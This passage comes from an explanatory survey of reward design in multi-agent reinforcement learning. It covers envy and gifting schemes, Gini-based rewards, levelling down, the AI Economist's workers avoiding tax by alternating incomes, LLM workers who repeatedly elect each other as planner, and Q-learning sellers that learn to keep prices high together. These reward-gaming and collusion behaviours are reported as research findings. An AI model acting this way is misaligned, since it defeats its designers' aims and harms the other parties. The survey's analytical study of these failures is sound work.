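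An agent could therefore gain by never showing what it can do, as long as the envy penalty it avoids is larger than the reward from the apples it gives up. In Harvest this would be hard to distinguish from good behaviour, because the designer wants agents to eat slowly and steadily. In a warehouse, where more work is better, it would be gaming. The Harvest results give no sign of it, since average returns went up. A designer could rule it out by fixing each agent's range in advance, but would have to know how much each agent can earn.

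### Gifts between agents

Instead of writing a fairness term, a designer can let agents reward one another. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a second beam, which splits a gift of 1 point among all the agents in range. They tried three ways to pay for the gifts:

- **From the giver's own reward:** each gift costs the giver 1 point.
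- **From a fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 points per round, but can't keep them.
- **From a budget that grows:** an agent can give away 1 point for every 2 apples it collects.

Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of budget overharvested for a long time before they recovered. Agents that had their gifts deducted from their own rewards avoided this and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 rounds earlier.

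Generosity doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Early in training, the agents acted largely at random and often gave points away by accident. They lost points by giving only if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup believe the agents learned to hit others with the ordinary beam to get them out of the way and avoid that loss. By the time apples ran short, they were already good at hitting each other, and could keep the number of active harvesters down to what the apples could support. Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts encouraged restraint for a while. When they switched off both beams, the agents that had lost points by giving became greedy more slowly than the rest.

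In every version, agents eventually stopped giving almost entirely. Each agent does best by accepting gifts and offering none, which is ordinary free riding. Lupu and Precup argue that lasting generosity would require a way to recognise cheats, which their agents lacked because they couldn't tell one another apart.

A giver can also take advantage of an agent that has learned to work for gifts. Chelărescu's master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested agents that account for how their gifts will change what the recipient learns. In one game, an agent can earn a reward of 1.1 by going through a door, but only while another agent holds a lever, which reduces that agent's reward by 1. Both gain only if the gift is between 1 and 1.1. One agent learned to pull the lever in return for gifts, and the other then stopped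 giving. The first agent kept pulling the lever at a loss, although it could have avoided the loss by staying where it was.

Chelărescu then let agents refuse gifts. This ended the exploitation, but also the cooperation, and both agents finished with 0.

In Cleanup, one agent ate apples and gave the other points for cleaning. The cleaner ended up with about 100 points and the giver with about −60. Without gifts, each would have earned about 5. Whenever the giver tried to give less, the cleaner stopped working.

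## Equality scores for a whole group, from 2019

The envy, guilt and angle terms score each agent separately by comparing it with the others. A designer can instead compute one equality score from the whole group's incomes and reward every agent for improving it. Most such scores depend only on the relative sizes of incomes, so a group can improve its score by making its richest member poorer.

### Three measures of equality

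The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality within countries, adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and compares the result with total income. For *n* agents with incomes x₁ to xₙ:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · total income)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when all n agents earn the same and 1 − 1/n when one agent earns everything. A designer who wants a score that rises with equality can use 1 − G.

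The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of incomes (roughly, how far a typical agent is from the average) divided by the average. Lower values mean more equality. A third option is to use the worst-off agent's reward as the score, which doesn't rise when only better-off agents earn more.

Suppose four agents earn 10, 4, 4 and 2. The gaps within the six pairs add up to 24. The formula counts each pair twice, so G is 48/(2 × 4 × 20) = 0.30 and the equality score is 0.70. Now suppose a fine destroys 6 of the richest agent's income.

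| | Incomes 10, 4, 4, 2 | Incomes 4, 4, 4, 2 | Nobody earns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Equality score (1 − Gini) | 0.70 | 0.893 | 0/0, or 1 with the usual fix |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0/0, or 0 with the usual fix |
| Worst-off agent's reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total income + 50 × equality score | 55 | 58.6 | 50 with the usual fix |

One agent has lost 6 and nobody has gained, which is called levelling down. Yet if the reward is total income plus 50 times the equality score, it rises from 55 to about 58.6.

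The last column shows a related problem. When nobody earns anything, the Gini index and the coefficient of variation are both 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Programmers usually avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which makes an idle group count as perfectly equal. The idle group receives 50, only 5 less than the group that earned 20. If the reward also subtracted more than 5 in total for the four agents' effort, they would do better by staying idle.

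Whether destroying income is gaming depends on what else the agents could do. Raising the poorest agent's income from 2 to 4 would bring the reward to 61.8, and splitting the 20 equally would bring it to 70. If the agents could do either of these but destroyed income instead, they failed to learn a higher-scoring option. But if they can only fine one another, destroying the 6 scores higher than leaving it alone, so the flaw is in the reward.

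A smaller weight on equality would help, since destroying the 6 raises the reward only if the weight is above about 31. But the right weight depends on how much the agents earn. If all four incomes were a tenth as large, the Gini index would be the same, but a weight of just over 3 would be enough for the destruction to raise the reward.

Moral philosophers use cases like this to argue against valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, making the rich poorer is an improvement in at least one respect even when it helps nobody, which many people find hard to accept. Defenders of equality can reply that it is one value among several, and that the loss outweighs it. Other philosophers care about how badly off the poorest are rather than the gap between rich and poor. The worst-off measure follows this view, and it is 2 both before and after the fine.

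### The Fair-Efficient Network

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a reward that is highest when a group is both productive and equal. Each agent receives:

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the group's average uᵢ, and *c* is the most an agent can earn in one step. The numerator measures how much of the available resource the group is using. The denominator grows as the agent's average reward moves away from the group's in either direction, and ε, set to 0.1, prevents division by zero.

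Suppose four agents share a machine that gives 1 per step to whichever agent is using it. If they take equal turns, ū is 0.25 and each agent receives a reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. If one agent never leaves the machine, its reward is about 0.08 and the others each receive about 0.23. The reward falls towards zero as use of the machine does, so the agents can't earn a high reward by being equally idle.

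Jiang and Lu prove that the best set of policies uses the whole resource and shares it equally. If some of the resource were idle, the agents could divide it in proportion to what they already have. That would raise the average, ū, without changing any agent's position relative to it, so every agent's reward would go up. If the shares are unequal, agents above the average can give up some of their share for others to take.

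The proof assumes that whatever one agent gives up, another can use. In the four-income example, with *c* at 10, the richest agent would raise its reward from 0.45 to 1.44 by throwing away 6 of its income. Sharing the total income of 20 equally would give every agent 5, so throwing income away isn't the best plan when agents can pass it on. But if the richest agent earns more only because it is faster, and nobody else could do its extra work, this reward also encourages levelling down.

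A single policy had trouble learning to be both productive and equal, so Jiang and Lu built the Fair-Efficient Network, which gives each agent a controller that switches between four policies every 25 or 50 steps. One selfish policy pursues the agent's ordinary reward, and the other three learn to behave differently from one another. Trained controllers tended to choose the selfish policy when the agent was below average and one of the others when it was above.

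They first tested it on four agents sharing one spot on a small grid. Only the agent on the spot earns anything. In a second game, ten agents eat ghosts. Each ghost makes the agent that eats it larger and faster, so agents that get ahead early tend to stay ahead. The other methods in the table reward agents for their own earnings, for their own earnings with inequity aversion, or for a result the whole group shares.

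| Method | Spot in use | Variation | Worst-off agent | Ghosts eaten | Variation | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Group average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 527 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Worst-off agent's result | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 18 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |
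| The same reward, without the controller | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 251 | 0.06 | 23 |

The Fair-Efficient Network's agents shared the spot far more evenly than selfish agents did and left it empty only slightly more often. In the ghost game, equality did not reduce performance. The network's agents ate a few more ghosts than the selfish ones, though the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

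Rewarding everyone for the worst-off agent's result gives no reason to level down, but agents trained this way ate only 18 ghosts in total in the ghost game, while agents that moved at random ate 84. The worst-off agent's score was nearly always close to zero whatever the others did, so the agents had almost nothing to learn from. They failed to learn how to raise that score, since the network's agents achieved a much better result for the worst-off agent.

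The last row of the table also shows a learning failure, although it looks like levelling down. In the ghost game, agents with and without a controller had the same coefficient of variation, so a designer who tracked only that measure would miss that the agents without one ate less than a third as many ghosts. In the first game, Jiang and Lu confirmed that the agents without a controller earned much less of the reward they were trying to maximise. Adding the controller to the methods with group rewards also improved most of their results, but those methods still did worse than the full network.

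In a third game, five agents each make a different part of a product from gems they collect. Every product needs one of each part, so extra parts are wasted. The network's agents made 48 products, and those using the next best method made 23. Equality was a good proxy here because the number of products equals the output of the slowest agent.

### Equal distances and longer trips

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to equalise a cost. Their agents each have to reach a different goal on a flat map with obstacles, and the fairness score covers the distances they travel:

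fairness = average distance / (standard deviation of distances + ε)

This is the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation, so higher values mean more equality. A team that never moves scores 0, but any team can raise its score by travelling further. If three agents travel 2, 4 and 6, the score is about 2.4. If each then circles for another 4, the distances become 6, 8 and 10, and the score doubles although the gaps haven't changed. Agents with short trips could also wander until they had travelled as far as the others. This is a form of levelling down in which agents take on extra travel instead of giving up income.

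Aloor and colleagues trained teams of three agents with a reward that depended on each agent's distance from an assigned goal. One way of assigning the goals minimised the team's total distance, and another minimised the longest distance any agent had to cover. They then added a reward based on the fairness score to the second method. In tests, teams of three to ten agents chose their own goals.

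Compared with teams trained on the shortest total distance, teams trained with both the fairer assignment and the fairness reward were on average 21 per cent fairer and travelled 7 per cent further. That comparison changes two things at once. The effect of the fairness reward alone is clearer when the assignment stays the same:

| Agents | Fairness without the reward | Fairness with it | Total distance without the reward | Total distance with it |
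|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 10.58 | 11.68 |

With seven agents, the extra travel came with slightly more equality, a trade-off a designer might accept. When there were ten agents, they travelled 10 per cent further but were no more equal. Aloor and colleagues report that in crowded spaces, agents with no easy goal nearby loitered to improve their fairness reward.

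The longer trips in teams of ten look more like a learning failure than gaming. The agents had received rewards only in training, in teams of three, where the fairness reward didn't lengthen their trips. In teams of ten, they applied what they had learned to much more crowded conditions, and the longer trips didn't raise their fairness score. Habits that did no harm in small teams seem to have become wasteful in large ones. To settle the question, one could compute the full training reward for a team of ten that loiters and for one that goes straight to its goals. Comparing each agent's path with the shortest route to the goal it reached would also help distinguish agents that share the burden by taking distant goals from agents that merely circle.

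The fairness score alone would be a poor guide to which team did best. Among teams of ten, agents trained with randomly assigned goals had the highest score, 1.32, but they also travelled the furthest, and about a fifth never reached a goal. Aloor and colleagues also retrained the Fair-Efficient Network on this task, and only 10 per cent of its agents reached a goal.

### Who makes the catch

Inequality can also appear when every agent receives the same reward. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022), three pursuers chased one evader. When only the pursuer that made the catch earned the reward, the team did badly once its members were no faster than the evader. With a team reward, the pursuers kept catching the evader even when they moved at half its speed. They took on roles, with two herding the evader towards the third, which made most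 of the catches.

All three pursuers received the same reward, so by the measures above they were perfectly equal. Grupen and colleagues instead measured how much an agent's identity reveals about who makes the catch, with a score of 0 meaning it reveals nothing. The two herders are worse off only if a catch is worth something to them beyond the reward, for example if the agents represent people who are paid per catch. In the doctoral dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) concludes that a team reward is necessary for sophisticated coordination but doesn't by itself encourage fair behaviour.

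As a remedy, they made all three pursuers use the same policy. They proved that this makes catches independent of a pursuer's identity, as long as the pursuers are otherwise identical and their starting positions are interchangeable. Sharing a policy evened out the catches, but it ruled out fixed roles, and the success rate fell sharply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9 of the evader's. A milder version, which penalises agents for acting differently from their teammates, reduced the success rate only slightly at speeds down to about 0.8 of the evader's. Below that, increasing fairness reduced the number of catches.

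The restriction caused the lost catches; the agents weren't gaming the measure. But the measure has the same weakness as the Gini index. Unrestricted teams also scored as fairer at low speeds because they caught the evader less often and, as Grupen and colleagues put it, "all agents share equitably in failure".

### Penalising the gap between two groups

A designer may care less about individual incomes than about whether one kind of agent does worse than another. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modified PPO, a standard training method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty for the gap between two groups:

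penalty = α · |gap in average reward over the last episode| + β · |gap in average predicted future reward|

The first part is based on what the groups have already earned, and the second on each agent's own estimate of what it will earn. The weights α and β set how much each part counts.

La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a game where agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Half the agents can move only every other turn, and the penalty applies to the gap between slow and fast agents. Fair-PPO reduced the gap by up to 50 to 60 per cent compared with ordinary PPO. But under the policy with the smallest gap, fast agents earned 56 per cent less than before and slow ones 53 per cent less. They called this counterintuitive because one might expect only the fast agents to earn less.

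This is worse than levelling down, since the group the penalty was meant to help also lost more than half its reward. The fall in both groups' rewards may also explain much of the improvement. Suppose fast agents earn 100 and slow ones 80. If every agent's reward falls by 55 per cent, the gap also shrinks by 55 per cent, from 20 to 9, but the slow agents still earn four-fifths as much as the fast ones. Dividing the gap by the average reward would remove this effect.

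The policy with the smallest gap used only the forward-looking part of the penalty. That part compares predictions, so training could in principle reduce it by making the predictions wrong. PPO limits this with a separate term that rewards accurate predictions. The gap in actual rewards did fall.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the version presented at the AAAI conference, compared Fair-PPO with other methods and added a simulated hospital. In the berry game, the Fair-Efficient Network had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents. It also had low rewards and a poor Gini index, because its agents ate so many berries that the supply ran out. A small gap between groups can hide large differences within them. If two slow agents earn 10 and 0 and two fast ones earn 5 each, the group averages are equal, but the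 equality score is only 0.625.

In the hospital, three learning agents direct patients to wards, send escorts to patients with impaired mobility, and move doctors between wards. The penalty applies to the gap between patients with impaired mobility and other patients.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups | Wait for an escort, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
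| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| Fair-PPO, second-smallest gap | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 223.17 | 11.76 | 4.54 |

The hospital with the smallest gap also treated the fewest patients, 35 per cent fewer than under ordinary PPO, so a designer should not rank these hospitals by the gap alone. Impaired patients, the only ones who need escorts, waited slightly longer for one than under ordinary PPO, so there is no sign that the gap shrank because they got better care. With different weights, Fair-PPO treated as many patients as ordinary PPO, but the gap fell by only 3 per cent. The Fair-Efficient Network treated more than twice as many patients and had the largest gap of the four.

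### Sharing computers among users who may lie

People who share computers have also exploited the rules for dividing them. One large search company gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee to keep them busy. Users soon added infinite loops to their code to keep the machines busy without producing anything. Users can also exploit a rule that divides machines in proportion to what each user asks for. If two users need 12 and 24 processors and there are 24 in all, they get 8 and 16. If the first user claims to need 24, they get 12 instead of 8.

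*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule under which users can't gain by lying about their needs. It extends max-min fairness, which gives priority to whoever has the smallest share, to users who need several resources at once. The rule finds each user's largest share of any one resource's total supply, and it raises these shares equally until some resource runs out.

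Suppose a cluster has 24 processors and 36 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 2 processors and 6 GB, so memory is A's main resource, and each task takes a sixth of it. Each of B's tasks needs 4 processors and 2 GB, and takes a sixth of the processors. The rule gives each user four tasks, which uses up all the processors. If the users split everything in half, each could run only three. Ghodsi and colleagues show that users never do worse under their rule than under an equal split.

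If A claims its tasks need 9 GB each, it gets more memory but only 6 processors, enough for three real tasks. If it claims they need only 3 GB each, it gets 12 processors and 18 GB, also enough for three.

The same is true of any other lie about what a task needs. To run more tasks, a liar would need more of every resource it uses, including its main one, so its largest fraction would have to rise. The rule would then raise everyone else's largest fraction too, giving every user more of every resource it needs. That is impossible, because under honest reports at least one resource that they all use had already run out.

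This argument assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions, so extra memory is useless without extra processors. It also assumes that each user has only one account. If A registered twice, the rule would divide the cluster three ways, and A could run about 5.1 tasks instead of 4.

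## Simulated economies whose workers avoid tax, from 2020

A designer who wants equality can also leave each agent's reward selfish and have a separate agent redistribute what the others earn. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which four workers learn to earn money while a planner learns what tax rates to charge them. Only the planner's reward depends on equality. The workers learned to cut their tax bills by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

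The workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on skill. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its total effort. Without taxes, the less skilled workers mostly gather materials and sell them to the most skilled one, which builds houses and ends up much richer.

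Each run has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, all the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's reward is equality (based on the Gini index) multiplied by productivity (the total number of coins).

Workers that face high taxes early in training can learn that earning isn't worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without tax first, then raised the highest rate the planner could charge from 10 to 100 per cent. In a revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021; followed by a 2022 article in *Science Advances*), they also phased in the penalty for effort. Most actions take effort but few earn coins, so unskilled workers that faced the full penalty could settle on doing nothing, a learning failure like that of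 the hunters that gave up on catching prey.

### How the learned taxes compared

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax, with the US federal rates of 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula gives the best marginal rate, the rate on the next coin earned, at each level of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe)

*G* is how much the government values an extra coin for someone above that income, relative to an extra coin for an average person. α is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity, *e*, is how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If *G* is 0.2 and α is 2, the formula gives a rate of 31 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87, but only 12 per cent for an elasticity of 3.

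In the 2020 experiments, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Equality was 47 per cent higher under the learned taxes than with no tax, and productivity was 11 per cent lower, so their product was about 31 per cent higher. The US rates scored lower than the Saez formula.

The 2021 version reports smaller leads over the formula, at 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. One reason may be that the formula was better tuned. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the workers' past incomes. In 2021, they tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the best results. With four workers, that value was about 3, while the usual estimate from incomes was 0.87.

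Trade accounts for much of the difference. When the top worker's tax rate rises, that worker buys less wood and stone, so the poorer workers also earn less. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In a simpler economy where this was true, with 100 workers that each made one decision, the planner learned nearly the same rates that the formula gives.

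With ten workers, the US tax rates often scored higher than the formula on equality times productivity, and on one map the planner's lead over the US rates wasn't statistically significant.

### Earning in alternate years

Suppose the tax rate is 40 per cent on the first 10 coins a worker earns in a year and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker that earns 10 in each of two years pays 4 each time, or 8 in all. If it earns 20 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 4 + 2 = 6. It has earned the same amount but moved half of it into the bracket with the lower rate.

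| Tax rates | Tax on 10 and 10 | Tax on 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 10, then 20% | 8 | 6 |
| 30% on everything | 6 | 6 |
| 20% up to 10, then 40% | 4 | 6 |

With a single rate, the timing of income doesn't affect the total tax. When rates rise with income, a worker who alternates between high and low income pays 2 more in tax, so steady earning is better. Zheng and colleagues found avoidance by alternating under both the Saez formula and the learned taxes, but not under the rising US rates.

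The method also depends on the government assessing each year separately. If the government taxed average income over both years, a worker who earned 20 in the first year and 0 in the second would owe the same 8 as one who earned 10 each year. The worker who earned 20 and 0 would pay 6 after the first year and another 2 after the second, when its average income had fallen to 10.

The workers in this economy could also shift income from one year to another with little loss of reward. Their reward depends on their accumulated coins and total effort, so ten hard days in one year lower that reward about as much as five in each of two years. Taxable income is the change in a worker's coins over the year. A builder could therefore buy materials in one year, which lowers its income for that year, and build with them in the next.

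Concentrating two years' income in one year can save tax even when rates don't fall steadily as income rises. On average, the 2021 planner set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side. If the rates were 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 50 per cent from there to 160, and 10 per cent above that, a worker that earned 160 in each of two years would pay 128 in tax, but one that earned 320 and then 0 would pay 80. A worker that earned 40 a year would raise its tax from 8 to 24 by earning 80 and then 0, because the extra income would fall in the middle bracket. This fits the finding that high-income workers were the ones that used the method, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls intertemporal tax avoidance.

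Alternating is gaming rather than a learning failure, because it gives the worker a higher reward than steady work for the same output and undermines the redistribution that the tax was meant to achieve. The revenue is shared equally among all workers, so the others lose money when one avoids tax. In the first example, with four workers, the avoider pays 2 less in tax but receives 0.5 less of the revenue, for a net gain of 1.5, while each of the others loses 0.5.

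The learned taxes outperformed the rival schedules despite this avoidance. Under the 2021 planner, the most skilled worker transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the rival schedules. Yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64 per cent more common, while incomes above 510 were 92 per cent less common. This pattern is consistent with workers aiming for the lower-taxed bracket, though the tax could also have changed their incomes in other ways.

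Zheng and colleagues describe the planner as effective despite the avoidance, and its score supports this. But workers also avoided tax under the Saez formula, so comparing the two doesn't show how much avoidance lowered the planner's score. One could measure this by retraining the planner with tax assessed on average income over the whole run. The planner couldn't make this change itself, because it could only choose the rates for the coming year.

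### What the planner's reward counts

A planner that learns can exploit its own reward too. Zheng and colleagues define equality for *n* workers as:

equality = 1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)

The extra factor makes equality exactly 0 when one worker has everything. Multiplying by total income gives a simpler expression for the planner's reward:

equality × productivity = total income − (sum of the gaps between all pairs)/(n − 1)

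The reward is a weighted sum of incomes in which each worker's weight depends only on their income rank. The *k*-th richest of *n* workers has a weight of 2(*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With four workers, the weights are 0 for the richest, then 2/3, 4/3, and 2 for the poorest. For incomes of 10, 4, 4 and 2, the reward is 0 + 2.67 + 5.33 + 4 = 12.

If the richest worker loses 6 of income, the reward is still 12. The product never rises merely because somebody loses money, since no weight is negative, whereas a reward that adds an equality bonus to total income can. An idle group scores 0, however equal its members are. But the planner has no reason to protect the part of the richest worker's income that exceeds the next worker's, except as a source of tax or trade for the others.

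The planner can't destroy coins directly, because all the revenue goes back to the workers, but it can set taxes that discourage the richest from working. Suppose such a tax cuts the top income from 10 to 4 and raises the bottom one from 2 to 3. Total income falls from 20 to 15, but the planner's reward rises from 12 to 14. Whether this defeats the designer's aim depends on how much output the designer would give up for one more coin for the poorest. In the experiments, the most skilled worker also bought materials from the others, so discouraging it usually had a drawback.

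The weights also show that tax avoidance lowers the planner's reward. When the richest of four workers avoids 2 in tax, the other three each lose 0.5. Those three workers' weights add up to 4, so the planner's reward falls by 2.

A small change to the formula can make levelling down profitable. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated several governments that compete for capital. Each government's reward in a given period is the logarithm of output multiplied by 1 − Gini. If total income stands in for output, the three versions compare as follows:

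| Planner's reward | Incomes 10, 4, 4, 2 | Incomes 4, 4, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total × (1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)) | 12 | 12 |
| Total × (1 − Gini) | 14 | 12.5 |
| Logarithm of total × (1 − Gini) | 2.10 | 2.36 |

Without the extra factor, the richest worker's income has a weight of 1/4, so destroying part of it lowers the reward. With the logarithm, destroying it raises the reward, because a loss of 30 per cent of total income reduces the logarithm by only about 12 per cent, which is less than the gain in equality. Guo and colleagues introduced the logarithm to keep the numbers small, but it also changes which outcomes give the government a higher reward.

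Their results show no sign that governments exploited this. With two groups, their training method lowered inequality in income and wealth by about 5 per cent compared with a standard method, and raised average output by 4.1 per cent. A fixed formula, rather than anything the households learned, moves capital out of groups with above-average capital taxes.

### Lower tax bills that aren't evasion

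Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a much larger simulator, with up to 10,000 households and starting data from a US survey of household finances. They reported "tax evasion behavior" in trained households, which paid less tax and had much higher utility than households that acted at random or followed an older optimisation method.

But a household in TaxAI chooses only how much to save and how many hours to work, and can't hide income from the government. The trained households worked and consumed less, which reduced the amounts they were taxed on. Economists have long expected taxes to discourage work, and the Saez formula accounts for this through the elasticity. Showing avoidance would require finding households that paid less tax than others with the same total income, wealth and spending.

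When Mi and colleagues give the government the aim of economic growth, they reward it with each year's percentage change in output, which can favour a crash and recovery over steady output. If output falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the changes are −50 and +100 per cent, so the government's total reward is +50. Constant output would earn it nothing. Mi and colleagues describe rising output rather than such cycles, but the government they trained for growth did sacrifice household welfare to achieve it. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of output would remove the gain from a crash and recovery, apart from the effect of discounting.

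Simulating real tax evasion requires an action that conceals income and some chance of getting caught. Goumagias and Hristu-Varsakelis (2018) included both in *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms*. Their simulated firm learned how much tax to evade when it faced random audits, penalties and occasional amnesties. They built their model to study evasion, whereas Zheng and colleagues' workers found a way to avoid tax in a game about building houses.

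### Language models as workers and planners

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model with 8 billion parameters to play both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a written biography, which might describe an entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes, and chooses how many hours to work each week. The planner reads a summary of past results and proposes new tax rates.

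With the seven US brackets, the planner's rates raised the measure of social welfare by 93 per cent over the US schedule, while rates from a search based on Saez's approach raised it by 114 per cent. The planner therefore did worse in this comparison, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez solutions. *TaxAgent* (2025), which tested another language-model planner in a different simulation, reports that its planner did better than the Saez formula.

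Karten and colleagues report no tax avoidance, but their workers wouldn't have gained from alternating between high and low incomes. A worker's utility at each step depends on its income and hours at that step, not on the money it has accumulated, so the best number of hours is the same at every step with the same taxes and rebate. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are less likely to avoid tax than other learning agents.

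The welfare measure divides each worker's utility by its income before tax, to give more weight to the poor, and adds up the results. A worker that earns 100 and has a utility of 18 contributes 0.18, while one that earns 25 and has a utility of 8 contributes 0.32. A planner could therefore score higher by making everyone earn less, even if they all became worse off. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiment, so the planner doesn't seem to have done this.

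Some workers exploited the way the group chose its planner, who controlled the tax rates. In a version with three workers and regular elections, two of them repeatedly voted each other into the job, and redistribution favoured them. Their utility stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower.

### From simulated workers to taxpayers

Zheng and colleagues also tested their taxes on people recruited online and paid according to their performance in the game. They fixed the tax rates in advance, with the highest rates on middle incomes, and cut the bracket limits to a third because people earned less than the trained agents. In 51 games with 58 participants, the learned rates gave about the same equality times productivity as the Saez and US rates. Only the advantage over no tax was statistically significant. In a separate set of 60 games, the learned rates did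 significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the poorest players.

These trials offer little evidence on whether people would alternate between high and low incomes. The game had no trading, so players couldn't buy materials in one year and build in the next, although they could still save materials they had gathered. The screen also showed how many more houses would be profitable in the current tax year, which may have encouraged players to plan one year at a time. Unlike the trained agents, people also often blocked one another's access to materials.

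The agents had also practised under taxes for 400 million steps, or about 400,000 complete runs. No taxpayer gets that much experience, though some can pay an accountant for advice. The simulation can show that a tax schedule rewards alternating incomes, but not how many people would alternate theirs or whether their jobs would let them. Language-model economies don't fill this gap yet. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes them as small and tightly constrained, often with only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact.

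Starting from the law itself may be more useful for finding loopholes in real tax law. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes translating legal text into a formal language that a planning program can search. The program could look for sequences of legal steps that lower a tax bill, and it would not first need to predict how ordinary taxpayers behave. Someone would still have to decide which sequences lawmakers intended to allow.

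## Pricing and trading agents that defeat the market's purpose, from 2020

Many commercial agents have a narrower job than the workers in the simulated economies. They set prices or place orders, and their reward is the owning firm's profit. That reward usually produces the behaviour the owner wants, but this behaviour can defeat the market designer's aim. A stock exchange relies on traders whose orders push prices towards what shares are worth. A competition regulator or online marketplace relies on sellers undercutting one another. It doesn't normally add a penalty for high prices to the agents' rewards, because a seller that charges too much should lose customers to its rivals. In simulations, however, learning sellers have often stopped undercutting one another without any agreement to do so.

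### How two sellers learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. In every period both sellers choose a price at the same time. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is:

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be a price of about 1.47 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The formula gives these profits per 100 potential buyers:

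| Price of A | Price of B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Both sellers earn more at 1.92 than at 1.47, so high prices increase their rewards while defeating the purpose of the market. But while B charges 1.92, A can earn 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66. High prices can last only if something keeps each seller from making that cut.

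The sellers learned by Q-learning. Unlike the agents in the penalty game, they also counted future profit and could react to what had just happened. After charging price *p* in situation *s*, a seller updates its estimate for that pair:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [profit + δ · (highest Q in the next situation)]

The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The discount factor δ was 0.95. In the main experiment, sellers chose prices at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

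Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profit had moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main experiment it was 85 per cent, or a profit of about 32 per seller. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Nobody had programmed the sellers to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

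At middling settings, sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 19 months at one price change a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier.

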